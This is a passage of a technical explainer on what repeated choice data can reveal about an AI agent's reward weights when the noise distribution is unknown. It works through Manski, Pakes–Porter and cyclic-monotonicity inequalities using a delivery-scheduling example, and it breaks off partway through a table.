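# What choice data can and cannot pin down about an AI system's reward weights when the noise distribution is unknown

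## Choices, reward weights and unknown noise

A discrete choice model describes mathematically how a person, firm or computer program picks one option from a finite list. Economists use such models to infer objectives from choices, for instance to estimate how much a commuter would pay to save ten minutes. Computer scientists do much the same when they infer a reward function, a numerical statement of what counts as success, from the behaviour of a person or machine. Choices also depend on things the observer does not see, which the model groups together as noise. An observer who knows the exact noise distribution can often work out the relative importance of each consideration, but one who does not can usually only narrow it to a range.

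### The parts of the model

Take an AI agent that schedules deliveries. Every morning it picks between a fast plan and a safe plan. An observer records two features of each plan, meaning two measurable properties: the minutes it saves against a standard route, and the risk it avoids, on some fixed scale. The reward weights are the numbers that say how much each feature counts in the agent's objective. (Econometricians call them the common parameter.) Let the weight on time be 1 and the weight on risk be w. The index of a plan is the weights times the features, summed:

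index = minutes saved + w × risk avoided

Suppose the fast plan saves 20 minutes and avoids 3 units of risk, while the safe plan saves 16 minutes and avoids 4 units. The indices are 20 + 3w and 16 + 4w, so the gap in favour of the fast plan is 4 − w. An agent that chose by the index alone would always take the fast plan if w were below 4 and never take it if w were above 4.

Actual choosers are less regular than that, so the model adds two terms that the observer does not see. A fixed effect is a liking for an option that stays the same across one chooser's repeated choices, such as a constant preference for fast plans, however many minutes they save. Noise is everything else that affects an option's value on one occasion, such as a weather warning in that morning's input, the wording of the request, or random sampling in the agent's software. The agent picks the plan with the highest total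 of index, fixed effect and noise. A plan's choice probability is the share of mornings on which the agent picks it, among mornings with the same features.

Pakes and Porter (2021) analyse this structure for any finite number of options in *Moment Inequalities for Multinomial Choice with Fixed Effects*. They allow any relationship between the fixed effects and the features. This matters in practice because an agent that favours fast plans may also be the one that gets the most tempting fast plans. Their approach requires panel data, with at least two choices by each chooser or group. A group can be one person followed over time, a market with many buyers or, for an AI system, one version of a model that answers many requests.

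Pakes and Porter's only substantive restriction on the noise is stationarity, which means that, given the features and the fixed effects, the noise has the same distribution on each occasion. That distribution can have any shape, and the noise can be correlated across options and across days. Comparing the same chooser on two occasions then gives inequalities between choice probabilities that the true weights must satisfy.

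Choice data can identify only the relative weights. If both weights, the fixed effects and the noise are all multiplied by seven, the agent makes exactly the same choices. Manski and Thompson (1985), in *Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation*, make the general point that binary choices do not reveal the scale of the weights unless the scale of the noise is fixed. Setting the weight on time to 1 solves this problem and makes w the number of minutes that the agent gives up to avoid one unit of risk. It also assumes that the agent prefers to save time.

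### Why the noise matters

With fixed effects set aside, suppose that the agent takes the fast plan 73% of the time. The index gap this implies depends on the noise distribution. With two options, only the difference between their noise terms matters, and McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, writes the choice probability as F(gap), where F is the cumulative distribution function of that difference. If the difference is logistic, F(gap) = 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), and the gap is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. If it is standard normal, the gap is about 0.61. The observer may instead know only that the difference has median zero, so that the noise favours either plan equally often. Manski and Thompson show that the gap is then positive exactly when the choice probability exceeds one half, so a share of 73% implies only that the gap is above zero.

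The gaps of 0.99 and 0.61 are in different units, because the standard logistic distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.81 and the standard normal has a standard deviation of 1. Measured in standard deviations, the gaps are 0.55 and 0.61, which are close. The shape of the noise therefore makes little difference in this example, though it may in others.

It stops being one as soon as the observer wants w itself. Call the pair of plans above, where the gap is 4 − w and the agent takes the fast plan 73% of the time, the four-minute pair. Suppose there is also an eight-minute pair, with the same difference in risk but eight minutes at stake, so that the gap is 8 − w, and the agent takes the fast plan there 99% of the time. If the noise is centred on zero and has the same shape and the same (unknown) spread at both pairs, the two shares are enough to solve for the spread and w. The results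 below use four shapes, all from McFadden's list of models for binary choice. The last column gives the share that each solution predicts at a further pair with only two minutes at stake.

| Assumed noise | Implied w | Predicted share for the fast plan at a two-minute pair |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.5 | 60% |
| Normal | 2.6 | 40% |
| Logistic | 2.9 | 31% |
| Cauchy (very heavy tails) | 3.9 | 2% |
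| Median zero, shape unknown | any value below 4 | no prediction |

With the same two observed shares, a unit of risk could be worth half a minute or nearly four minutes, depending on the noise curve, which many analysts choose for convenience. Every row fits both shares perfectly, so goodness of fit doesn't help choose between the curves.

As the last column shows, observing the agent's choices on the two-minute pair would rule out most of these candidates. If the agent takes the fast plan there 40% of the time, normal noise fits and the other three shapes do not. But this works only if the noise has the same distribution at every pair, and there is often no reason to believe that. An agent may well be more erratic when the stakes are large.

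Manski and Thompson built examples in which choice probabilities are a poor guide to the index because the spread of the noise varies. In one, the index rises steadily with a feature z, but the spread of the noise rises faster. The choice probability climbs until z reaches zero and then falls back towards one half, even though the index keeps rising. In another, the spread is proportional to the size of the index. The choice probability then takes one value wherever the index is positive and another wherever it is negative, so it shows only the index's sign. They then fitted a standard logit model, which assumes logistic noise of constant spread, to simulated data of this kind, with 1,000 trials per experiment and samples of 25 to 400 choices. The bias varied substantially with the pattern of the noise and the range of the feature. It was also very close to the bias that would remain with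 unlimited data, so collecting more choices would not have removed it.

### Identification, and what the identified set contains

That last finding depends on the difference between identification and estimation, which matters throughout this subject. Identification concerns what an observer would learn from unlimited data of a given kind, with every choice probability known exactly, while estimation concerns how close one can get with the data at hand. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) treats them as separate tasks: an analyst needs a computable description of the set of parameters that the assumptions allow, then a method to estimate that set, and then a method to test hypotheses and build confidence sets.

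The delivery agent shows the difference when we assume only that the noise has median zero. The agent takes the fast plan less than half the time at the two-minute pair, so 2 − w is negative and w exceeds 2. It takes the fast plan more than half the time at the four-minute pair, so w is below 4. The eight-minute pair doesn't narrow this interval, and neither would any number of further choices among the same three pairs. Manski and Thompson show that, in general, data can separate the true weights from a rival set only if the observer sees, with positive probability, features at which the two give the index different signs. Telling w = 2.5 from w = 3.5 therefore requires a pair that trades between 2.5 and 3.5 minutes against a unit of risk. A three-minute pair would do this and would halve the interval.

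The interval is an identified set, meaning all the weights consistent with the assumptions and with unlimited data of the given kind. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses the term partial identification only when the data and assumptions exclude some of the parameter's logically possible values but leave more than one. The paper also invokes the Law of Decreasing Credibility, the principle that conclusions become less believable as the assumptions behind them become stronger. Specialists in partial identification therefore recommend trying a series of assumptions, from weak ones to strong ones such as logistic noise, and checking how much each one narrows the set and how much less believable it makes the conclusions.

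Bounds are sharp when the data and assumptions cannot rule out any weight inside them. Under Pakes and Porter's definition, a weight belongs to the sharp set if some noise distribution permitted by the assumptions would, combined with that weight, produce exactly the observed choice probabilities. For the delivery agent, any w between 2 and 4 implies three index gaps, against which the observed shares (40%, 73% and 99%) can be plotted. The 40% share falls at a negative gap, and the 73% and 99% shares fall at successively larger positive gaps, so an increasing curve can be drawn through all three points and through 50% at zero. That curve is a permitted noise distribution, so every w in the interval remains possible, even if the observer also assumes that the noise has the same (unknown) distribution at all three pairs.

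Proofs of this kind are usually longer. Mbakop (2023), in *Identification in Some Discrete Choice Models*, notes that researchers have established sharpness in only a few cases, with arguments that fail when the model changes slightly. Valid inequalities that don't use all the available information give an outer region, a set that contains the identified set but may be larger. For example, an observer who ignored the two-minute pair would report that w is below 4, which is true but less precise than the data allow.

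The weights are point identified when, once the scale is fixed, the identified set contains a single value. Without fixed effects and with median-zero noise, this requires rich variation in the features. Roughly, no feature can be a combination of the others, and at least one must vary continuously over the whole real line. The weight on risk is then the exchange rate at which the agent's choice probability crosses one half.

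This simple reading fails when there are fixed effects, because the choice probability of an agent with a standing preference for fast plans crosses one half at a different point. Manski (1987), in *Semiparametric Analysis of Random Effects Linear Models from Binary Panel Data*, showed that repeated choices can still recover the weights up to scale, provided that the noise is stationary with unbounded support and the features vary enough over time. However, Chamberlain (2010), in *Binary Response Models for Panel Data*, showed that if the features are bounded and the fixed effects are unrestricted, point identification is possible only when the noise is logistic, even if the observer knows the noise distribution exactly. Most realistic features are bounded, including the number of minutes a delivery plan can save. For these features, a single value for w comes from the logistic assumption,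 and anyone who does not accept that assumption should expect a set of values.

### Rewards in training and objectives inferred from behaviour

The delivery agent so far makes isolated choices. Reinforcement learning, in which a machine learning system improves by trial and error, deals with choices that have later consequences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) sets out the common framework. A reward function r(s, a) gives the payoff from action a in state s, and a policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. The best policy maximises the expected value of r(s₀, a₀) + βr(s₁, a₁) + β²r(s₂, a₂) and so on. Reinforcement learning uses the reward to find a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from observed behaviour, often as a weighted sum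 of features like the index above. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, which is close to the delivery example, researchers used a model with 360 million parameters to infer from 110 million Google Maps trips how people trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery when choosing a route.

The inverse problem is ambiguous even without noise. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. A less trivial example is potential shaping, which uses a function of the state to change the reward without changing behaviour.

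Researchers in the two fields also interpret the noise differently. Economists usually assume that the chooser does what is best on each occasion and looks random only because the observer has less information. Much work in inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes that the chooser prefers to randomise, or treats departures from the best action as mistakes. Rawat and Rust show that the economists' model with a standard noise distribution and the model with a preference for randomising give the same logit formula for the choice probabilities. Choice data that fit the formula therefore cannot show which of these two models is right.

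It is easy to confuse two objectives of an AI system, the training reward and the inferred objective. The training reward is what the developers used to shape the system. Sometimes they know it completely and don't need choice data to discover it, as in chess, where it is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The inferred objective is the set of weights that accounts for what the trained system does. Suppose the warehouse trained its delivery agent with a weight of 1 on risk. The choices above imply a weight between 2 and 4, so the agent does not act as if it maximised its training reward, at least if the noise has median zero and there are no fixed effects. Training may have stopped too early, or risk may have been correlated with something else that the reward penalised. If the training weight had been 3, the choices would have been compatible with it, but equally compatible with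 2.2 or 3.8. In either case, the inferred weights summarise behaviour over the observed range of plans and are not evidence that the software stores a number called w.

The two questions are connected when developers cannot write down a reward. Rawat and Rust cite the complaint of Christiano and colleagues that reinforcement learning offers no guidance on the right reward for training a robot to "clean a table or scramble an egg". In such cases, developers can infer a reward from human choices and train a system on it. Any error in the inferred weights then becomes part of the training reward, and that reward does not by itself determine what the trained system ends up pursuing.

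### Where the methods came from

Logit formulas for binary choice go back at least to the 1940s. The economist Daniel McFadden connected the version for several options to a theory of choosers who maximise utility, and *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972) is an early statement of the method. McFadden later recalled in Access Magazine how his team tested it by forecasting demand for San Francisco's BART railway before it opened. Officials had forecast that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team predicted 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. But McFadden says the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons", since it had overestimated how willing people were to walk to a station and how much they would keep using buses. Accurate predictions therefore do not prove that a model's weights are right.

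Charles Manski's *Maximum score estimation of the stochastic utility model of choice* (1975) dropped the assumption about the shape of the noise. Its method looks for the weights that correctly predict the most choices, where a prediction is correct if the chosen option has the highest index. The method uses only the ranking of the indices, not the distances between them. A small change in the weights usually changes no predictions, so a whole interval of weights typically achieves the best score. Chamberlain (1980) showed how to handle fixed effects in panels with logistic noise, and Manski (1987) did so for stationary noise of unknown shape.

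Machine learning researchers came to the problem separately. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterises the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal. They called the size of this set degeneracy and proposed rules of thumb for picking one member, such as the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. An econometrician in Manski's tradition would have reported the whole set, largely because the two fields use the answer for different purposes. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert it learns from, judged by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This is good enough for copying a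 skill, but much less useful for predicting what a system would do when time and risk trade off in a way that nobody has yet observed.

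## How repeated choices yield inequalities on the weights

We need limits on w that hold for any shape of noise if we want to predict how a delivery agent would trade time against risk on unobserved plans. Comparing a plan's share with one half no longer provides these limits once there are fixed effects. Manski (1987) instead uses only how the share changes when the same agent faces different features.

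### Two options on two occasions

An agent chooses between plan A and plan B on two occasions. Let v₁ and v₂ be the index gaps on the two occasions, meaning A's index minus B's. Let c be the same gap for the fixed effects, which has no subscript because it doesn't change, and let u₁ and u₂ be the gaps in the noise. The agent picks A on occasion t when

vₜ + c + uₜ > 0, which is the same as uₜ > −(vₜ + c).

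The agent picks A when the noise exceeds a threshold, and a higher index gap lowers that threshold. Suppose v₁ = 2, v₂ = 3 and c = −4, so the agent has a strong standing preference for B. It picks A on the first occasion if the noise exceeds 2 and on the second if the noise exceeds 1. By stationarity, the noise has the same distribution on both occasions. Any noise value above 2 is also above 1, so the agent is at least as likely to pick A the second time.

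The argument holds for any value of c, because the fixed effect shifts both thresholds by the same amount and so cancels from the comparison. If c were 10 instead of −4, the thresholds would be −12 and −13, and the second would still be lower by one.

The observer does not see c, and with only two choices per agent does not see any single agent's choice probability either. What the observer does see is a share: among all the agents that met these features on the first occasion and those features on the second, the fraction that picked A each time. These agents may have very different fixed effects, but they are the same agents on both occasions, so the mix of fixed effects is the same too. If no agent's probability falls, the average cannot fall. This gives Manski's inequality:

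if v₂ > v₁, then A's share on occasion 2 ≥ A's share on occasion 1.

Both shares are conditional on the features of both occasions, which is easy to overlook. One fleet of agents might like fast plans but usually meet mediocre ones, and take them 70% of the time. Another might dislike fast plans but usually meet excellent ones, and take them 40% of the time. Someone who compared the two fleets would conclude that improving fast plans makes agents less likely to choose them. Within each fleet, however, the share would rise as the fast plans improved.

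The cancellation also requires that the fixed effect, such as an agent's constant liking for fast plans, be added to the index, a requirement that Pakes and Porter call critical to their results. Their argument works for any function of the features, so the index doesn't have to be a weighted sum. But differences in w between agents don't cancel. If some agents care much more about risk relative to time than others do, the same change in features can raise the index gap for some and lower it for others, so the pooled share can move either way.

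The inequality has a strict and a weak version. Manski assumes that the noise has dense support, meaning that it has some chance of falling in any interval, however narrow or remote. Lowering a threshold then always adds some probability, so the share strictly rises whenever the index gap rises, and a constant share implies a constant gap. Mbakop drops this assumption and gets the weak version above, in which the share may stay the same even when the gap rises. In both versions, if the gap is the same on both occasions, the shares must be equal.

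The inequality depends only on the agents that switch. Suppose that A's share rises from 0.4 to 0.6 because 30% of the agents pick A both times, 30% pick B both times, 30% switch from B to A and 10% switch from A to B. The agents that never switch contribute equally to both shares, so they cancel when we subtract one share from the other. The rise of 0.2 is the 30% who moved towards A minus the 10% who moved away. The inequality therefore means that if A's index gap has risen, at least as many agents switch to A as switch away from it. Manski points out that Andersen's older method for logistic noise, from 1970, also relies only on the switchers. An agent that always picks the same plan may have an enormous fixed effect, so we can't learn anything about the weights from its choices.

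### From changes in shares to an interval for w

We bound the weights by using the inequality to infer changes in the index gap from changes in choice shares. If A's share has risen, we can rule out any candidate for w at which A's index gap would have fallen.

Suppose a new delivery agent has weight w on avoiding risk, with its weight on time again set to 1. On the first occasion, plan A saves 4 minutes more than plan B and avoids 1 unit less risk. On the second, it saves 5 minutes more and avoids 3 units less. A's advantage has changed by (1, −2) in (time, risk), so its index gap has changed by 1 − 2w. A's share rises from 0.4 to 0.6, so w must be below 0.5. If w were above 0.5, the gap would have fallen and the share could not have risen. If w were exactly 0.5, the gap would not have changed and the two shares would have to be equal.

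On a second pair of occasions, A's advantage changes by (−1, 4), and the index gap changes by 4w − 1. A's share rises again, so w must be above 0.25. Together, the two comparisons put w between 0.25 and 0.5, so the agent gives up between 15 and 30 seconds to avoid one unit of risk.

The inequality uses only the direction of the change in share, because without knowing the shape of the noise we can't convert the size of a change in share into the size of a change in the index. A rise from 0.40 to 0.41 would have given the same bound as a rise from 0.4 to 0.6, provided that the observer knew both shares exactly. It also doesn't matter that the share crossed one half.

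The two comparisons must share the same weights, but they can involve different agents, different fixed effects and even different kinds of noise. The noise could be logistic in the first comparison and heavily skewed in the second, as long as its distribution doesn't change between the two occasions within each comparison.

Setting the weight on time to 1 also assumed that the agent prefers to save time, which the data support here. Let the weights on time and risk be a and b, with either sign allowed. The comparisons require a − 2b > 0 and −a + 4b > 0. Neither comparison alone determines the signs of the weights, but adding them gives 2b > 0, so the agent prefers to avoid risk. Since a > 2b, it also prefers to save time.

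Another comparison could narrow the interval further. If A's advantage changed by (−1, 3), the index gap would change by 3w − 1, which would split the interval at w = 1/3. A rise in A's share would put w above 1/3, and a fall would put it below. A change of (1, 2) would not narrow the interval, because the gap would rise by 1 + 2w for every w in it, but it would test the model. If A became both faster and safer relative to B and its share fell, no w in the interval would be consistent with all three comparisons, and the observer would have to doubt stationarity or the choice of features.

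As with single choices, panel data can separate two candidate values only where they imply different signs. In a panel, the relevant sign is that of the change in the index gap. The values 0.3 and 0.45 both predict a rise in each of the first two comparisons, so those comparisons cannot separate them.

### Three or more options

With three options, a rise in an option's index no longer guarantees that its share won't fall. If one plan saves one minute more than before and another saves three minutes more, the first plan's share may well fall. An inequality for several options has to account for how the other options changed.

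One way around this is to compare the options with each other on a single occasion, assuming that the option with the highest index has the largest share. Chen and Lee (2018) explain in *Breaking the curse of dimensionality in conditional moment inequalities* that several researchers have used this rank-order principle. It holds if the noise is exchangeable across options, meaning that swapping the options' noise terms would leave their joint distribution unchanged. That is a strong assumption for a delivery agent, because a weather warning might count against two fast plans at once and not affect a slow one. Fixed effects also break the principle, since the most popular plan may have the largest share because of a standing preference for it.

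Pakes and Porter instead compare each option with itself across the two occasions. For a candidate set of weights, they compute the change in every option's index and rank the options by that change. If the candidate is the true one, the share of the top-ranked option cannot fall, and the same holds for the combined share of the top two, the top three, and so on, up to all the options except the bottom-ranked one. The last of these inequalities is equivalent to saying that the share of the bottom-ranked option cannot rise. With two options, the inequalities reduce to the weak form of Manski's inequality.

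We can see why by supposing that each agent's noise from the first occasion occurs again on the second. This would leave the second occasion's shares unchanged, because they depend on the noise only through its distribution, which is the same on both occasions. (In reality the noise will differ, and individual agents will switch in all directions, but the shares will be the same.) In this example, the noise is held fixed while the index of option 1 rises by 2, the index of option 2 rises by 1, and the index of option 0 stays the same. The table shows four noise draws for an agent whose indices and fixed effects add up to 5, 3 and 4 for options 0, 1 and 2 before the change, and to 5, 5 and 5 after it.

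| Noise for options 0, 1, 2 | Total values before | Choice before | Total values after | Choice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 1 | 5, 6, 5 | 1 | 5, 8, 6 | 1 |
| 0, 2.5, 2 | 5, 5.5, 6 | 2 | 5, 7.5, 7 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 6, 5, 5 | 0 | 6, 7, 6 | 1 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 8, 3, 4 | 0 | 8, 5, 5 | 0 |

With the noise fixed, the choice either stays the same or moves to an option whose index rose by more. If option 1 beat both rivals before the change, it beats them by a wider margin afterwards, so every noise draw that led to option 1 before the change still leads to it. Pakes and Porter call this a set inclusion, and it is the main step in their proof. The larger set has at least as much probability, so option 1's share cannot fall.

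The second row shows why the next inequality concerns the top two options together. Its noise draw leads to option 2 before the change and to option 1 afterwards, so option 2 can lose choices even though its index rose. But any draw that leads to one of the top two before the change still leads to one of them afterwards, so option 2 can lose choices only to option 1. An option in the middle of the ranking therefore has no restriction on its own share.

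When two options tie in the ranking, either can count as the higher one, which adds inequalities. In Pakes and Porter's example with four options, option 3 gains most, options 1 and 2 tie, and option 0 gains least. The inequalities then apply to option 3 alone, options 3 and 2, options 3 and 1, and options 1, 2 and 3 together.

Now suppose the delivery agent has three plans. On the second occasion, plan 0 is unchanged, plan 1 avoids two more units of risk than before, and plan 2 saves one more minute. The feature changes in (time, risk) are (0, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 0), so the index changes are 0, 2w and 1. The shares of plans 0, 1 and 2 change from (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) to (0.35, 0.40, 0.25).

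If w is below 0.5, including zero and negative values, then 2w is less than 1 and plan 2 has the largest gain. But plan 2's share fell from 0.30 to 0.25, so w cannot be below 0.5. At w = 0.5, plans 1 and 2 tie for the largest gain, so neither share can fall, but plan 2's did. If w is above 0.5, the ranking is plan 1, plan 2, plan 0. Plan 1's share rose from 0.30 to 0.40, and the combined share of plans 1 and 2 rose from 0.60 to 0.65, so both inequalities hold. The comparison therefore puts w above 0.5 but sets no upper limit.

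Plan 2 got faster but its share fell, so the agent must have valued plan 1's improvement in safety more than the minute that plan 2 saved. An analyst who applied the two-option rule to plan 2 alone would have wrongly rejected every value of w.

Pakes and Porter also proved that, for two occasions, their inequalities give sharp bounds under stationarity alone. With more occasions, each pair yields its own inequalities. Pakes and Porter left open whether these pairwise inequalities are enough to give sharp bounds. Later works, including *The Projection Solution to the Incidental Parameter Problem* (2026), characterise sharp sets for any number of occasions.

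### Cyclic monotonicity, and why it gives a wider bound

Shi, Shum and Song (2018), in *Estimating Semi-Parametric Panel Multinomial Choice Models Using Cyclic Monotonicity*, start from the same model and nearly the same assumptions but arrive at a different inequality. For two occasions, it is

sum over options of (change in share × change in index) ≥ 0.

In words, choices must on balance move towards the options whose indices rose more. The derivation uses W, the value the agent can expect from its best option before the noise is known. W depends on the indices of all the options. It is convex, which means that its graph curves upwards like a bowl, because taking a maximum and averaging over the noise both preserve that shape. The slope of W with respect to one option's index is that option's choice probability, because a tiny improvement in an option benefits the agent only when it picks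 that option. For example, if the agent picks plan 1 in 30% of cases, raising plan 1's index by 0.01 raises W by about 0.003.

A convex function never lies below its tangents. Let x and y be the lists of indices on the two occasions, and p(x) and p(y) the corresponding lists of choice probabilities. Then

W(y) ≥ W(x) + p(x)·(y − x) and W(x) ≥ W(y) + p(y)·(x − y),

where the dot means multiplying the lists item by item and adding up. Adding the two lines makes W disappear and leaves (p(y) − p(x))·(y − x) ≥ 0, which is the inequality above. Fixed effects enter x and y equally, so they drop out of y − x, and averaging over agents then gives a statement about observed shares. The general property, called cyclic monotonicity, covers chains of any number of points that return to where they started. Two occasions give the shortest chain. With two options, as Shi and colleagues note, the inequality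 reduces to Manski's result.

With three options, it is weaker than the ranking inequalities. For the three delivery plans, the sum is

(−0.05 × 0) + (0.10 × 2w) + (−0.05 × 1) = 0.2w − 0.05,

so the inequality gives only w ≥ 0.25, compared with w > 0.5 from the ranking.

Suppose w = 0.3, so the index changes are 1 for plan 2, 0.6 for plan 1 and 0 for plan 0. Pakes and Porter show that the cyclic monotonicity sum can be regrouped by steps down this ranking. Each step contributes the drop in index change multiplied by the change in the combined share of the options above it. The step from plan 2 to plan 1 contributes 0.4 × (−0.05) = −0.02, and the step from plan 1 to plan 0 contributes 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. The total is 0.01, so w = 0.3 satisfies cyclic monotonicity, which lets the gain at the second step offset the loss at the first. But it violates the ranking inequalities, which don't allow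 any combined share to fall, because plan 2's share fell by 0.05. The ranking inequalities imply cyclic monotonicity, because if no combined share falls, no term in the regrouped sum is negative, and so the sum can't be negative either.

The geometry is clearer if we let both weights vary again, with a on time and b on risk. The index changes of the three plans are 0, 2b and a. Each pair of weights is a point on a plane, and since the scale doesn't matter, only its direction from the origin counts. Cyclic monotonicity becomes 0.2b − 0.05a ≥ 0. The boundary of this linear inequality is a straight line through the origin, and all weights on one side of it, a half-space, are ruled out. A ranking inequality applies to all the weights that produce a certain ranking, which form a wedge, or cone. If the relevant share fell, the whole wedge is ruled out. Plan 2's share fell, which rules out the wedge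 where a is at least 2b and at least zero. Plan 0's share fell too, which rules out the wedge where neither a nor b is positive. The remaining weights satisfy both b > 0 and b > a/2.

So the ranking inequalities for this one comparison imply that the agent prefers to avoid risk, whatever its preference about time. Cyclic monotonicity does not imply this, because it allows a = −1 and b = −0.1, the weights of an agent that prefers slow and dangerous deliveries.

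The edges of the wedges depend only on how the features changed, but the slope of the cyclic monotonicity line also depends on how much each plan's share changed. In the next table, the feature changes and plan 1's gain of 0.10 stay the same, but the plans that lose share vary.

| Change in share of plans 0, 1, 2 | Ranking inequalities | Cyclic monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| −0.09, +0.10, −0.01 | w > 0.5 | w ≥ 0.05 |
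| −0.05, +0.10, −0.05 | w > 0.5 | w ≥ 0.25 |
| 0, +0.10, −0.10 | w > 0.5 | w ≥ 0.5 |

The two methods almost agree when all of plan 1's gain comes from plan 2. When most of the gain comes from plan 0, cyclic monotonicity gives a bound close to zero, even though the fall in plan 2's share is just as inconsistent with a low w as in the first case.

Shi and colleagues thought it unlikely that their inequalities capture all the information in the model, since the inequalities use only the convexity of W. They mention one property that is left out: an option's choice probability should not rise if its own index stays constant while no rival's index falls. The delivery example uses this property with the directions reversed. If w is below 0.5, both rivals' indices have fallen relative to plan 2's, so plan 2's share should not have fallen.

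In exchange, cyclic monotonicity makes estimation easier. Because the inequality is linear in the weights, estimation needs only convex optimisation, in which a search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Shi, Shum and Song (2016), in the working paper that preceded the published article, also describe the inequalities geometrically. Each comparison yields an arrow, calculated by multiplying each option's feature changes by its change in share and adding the results across options. For the three plans, the arrow is (−0.05, 0.20). The true weights must lie within 90 degrees of every arrow, so each arrow that points in a new direction removes more candidates. In a computed example with three options and three features, the set of remaining candidates shrank quickly as they raised the number of values each feature could take from two to four.

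Shi and colleagues compared their cyclic monotonicity estimator with the standard logit method for panels with fixed effects, using simulated choosers who picked among three options on two occasions. The features varied enough to determine the weights exactly, and the true second weight was 0.5 when the first was 1. With logistic noise and 2,000 choosers, the logit method was right on average, and the cyclic monotonicity estimator averaged 0.47. With heavy-tailed Cauchy noise, the logit method averaged 0.61 and the cyclic monotonicity estimator 0.48. Increasing the number of choosers from 250 to 2,000 under Cauchy noise reduced the average error from 0.18 to 0.11 for the logit method and from 0.12 to 0.02 for the cyclic monotonicity estimator. An observer who is confident that the noise is logistic therefore loses little accuracy by using the cyclic monotonicity estimator, and can lose more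 by using the logit method if that confidence is mistaken.

They also simulated a third occasion, which allows longer chains. Adding these chains to the estimator barely changed its accuracy, so they recommend starting with pairs of occasions.

The working paper applied the method to supermarket data on bathroom tissue, treating each of 54 stores as a chooser and each week as a choice occasion. Each store could have its own constant preference for each brand. The estimates suggested that shoppers respond more strongly to price when a brand is on sale. But the estimated extra response fell from 0.21 to 0.10 on the paper's scale when the sample grew from 10 weeks to 15, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

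### Maximum score

For two options, Manski's maximum score criterion for panels summarises in a single number how well a candidate satisfies all the inequalities. For each comparison, it adds the change in A's share if the candidate implies a rise in A's index gap, subtracts that change if the candidate implies a fall, and adds nothing if the candidate implies no change. At the level of single agents, a candidate gains one point for each agent that switched in the predicted direction and loses one for each that switched the other way. The 1975 version of maximum score counted correctly predicted choices instead of switches.

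For the two-plan agent, let A's share rise by 0.2 in the first comparison, as before, and by 0.1 in the second.

| Candidate w | First comparison | Second comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.25 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| exactly 0.25 | +0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| between 0.25 and 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0.3 |
| exactly 0.5 | 0 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| above 0.5 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The values of w with the highest score are exactly those between 0.25 and 0.5, the same interval that the inequalities gave. Manski introduced the criterion for cases in which the features vary enough to determine the weights, so that a single value achieves the maximum. Pakes and Porter proved that, with two options and stationary noise, the set of maximisers is the identified set even when the features vary too little to determine the weights.

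The proof relies on the true weights getting the maximum score in every comparison. That maximum is the absolute change in share, and the true weights reach it because the share can only move in the direction of the index gap. Candidate weights score lower by twice the absolute change in any comparison where they predict the wrong direction, and by the absolute change where they predict no change but the share moved. They cannot make up the difference in other comparisons, because the true weights already have the maximum there. The candidates that tie with the true weights are therefore those that violate no inequality.

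A positive score isn't enough to accept a candidate value of w. Values below 0.25 score 0.1 in the table, although the second comparison rules them out. Adding scores across comparisons lets a success in one offset a failure in another, much as cyclic monotonicity does across options. Accepting only the values with the highest score avoids the problem, but Pakes and Porter proved this only for choices between two options.

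Maximum score makes no use of comparisons in which the share stays the same. Suppose that in a third comparison A's advantage changes by (−1, 3) and its share is 0.5 on both occasions. The change in share is zero, so every candidate scores zero there and the maximisers are still the whole interval from 0.25 to 0.5. Under the weak form of the inequality this is correct, because the noise might never fall between the two thresholds, so the index gap could have changed without affecting any choice. If the noise can fall anywhere, as Manski assumed, an unchanged share means an unchanged gap, and w is exactly one third. *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) points out that the criterion drops this equality, and that the loss can matter when features take only a few distinct values, since comparisons with equal shares may then make up a non-negligible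 fraction of the data. To use the equality, though, an observer must know that the two shares are exactly equal, which no finite number of choices can establish.

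## Computing every inequality the assumptions imply

A candidate value of w that satisfies every known inequality is either compatible with the data or ruled out by an inequality that nobody has derived yet. For two occasions, the sharpness proof by Pakes and Porter excludes the second possibility. Mbakop later turned the main idea of that proof into an algorithm that derives the inequalities automatically.

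### Building a noise distribution for every candidate that passes

For every candidate that satisfies the inequalities, Pakes and Porter construct a stationary noise distribution that, combined with the candidate, produces exactly the observed choices. Every such candidate therefore belongs to the sharp set.

For example, in the first comparison of the two-plan agents, plan A's index gap was 4 − w on the first occasion and 5 − 3w on the second. As before, 30% of the agents picked A both times, 30% picked B both times, 30% switched from B to A and 10% switched from A to B. Manski's inequality implies that w is below 0.5, but we still need to show that every value below 0.5 is possible.

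Take w = 0.3, which makes the gaps 3.7 and 4.1. It helps to add the fixed effect to the noise and treat the total as a single number, the combined noise. An agent picks A on the first occasion if its combined noise is above −3.7, and on the second if it is above −4.1. These thresholds divide the possible noise values into three regions. Low noise (below −4.1) leads to B on either occasion, and high noise (above −3.7) leads to A on either occasion. Middle noise leads to B on the first occasion and to A on the second. Each agent draws noise twice, which gives nine combinations:

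| | Low noise on occasion 2 | Middle noise on occasion 2 | High noise on occasion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low noise on occasion 1** | B, then B | B, then A | B, then A |
| **Middle noise on occasion 1** | B, then B | B, then A | B, then A |
| **High noise on occasion 1** | A, then B | A, then A | A, then A |

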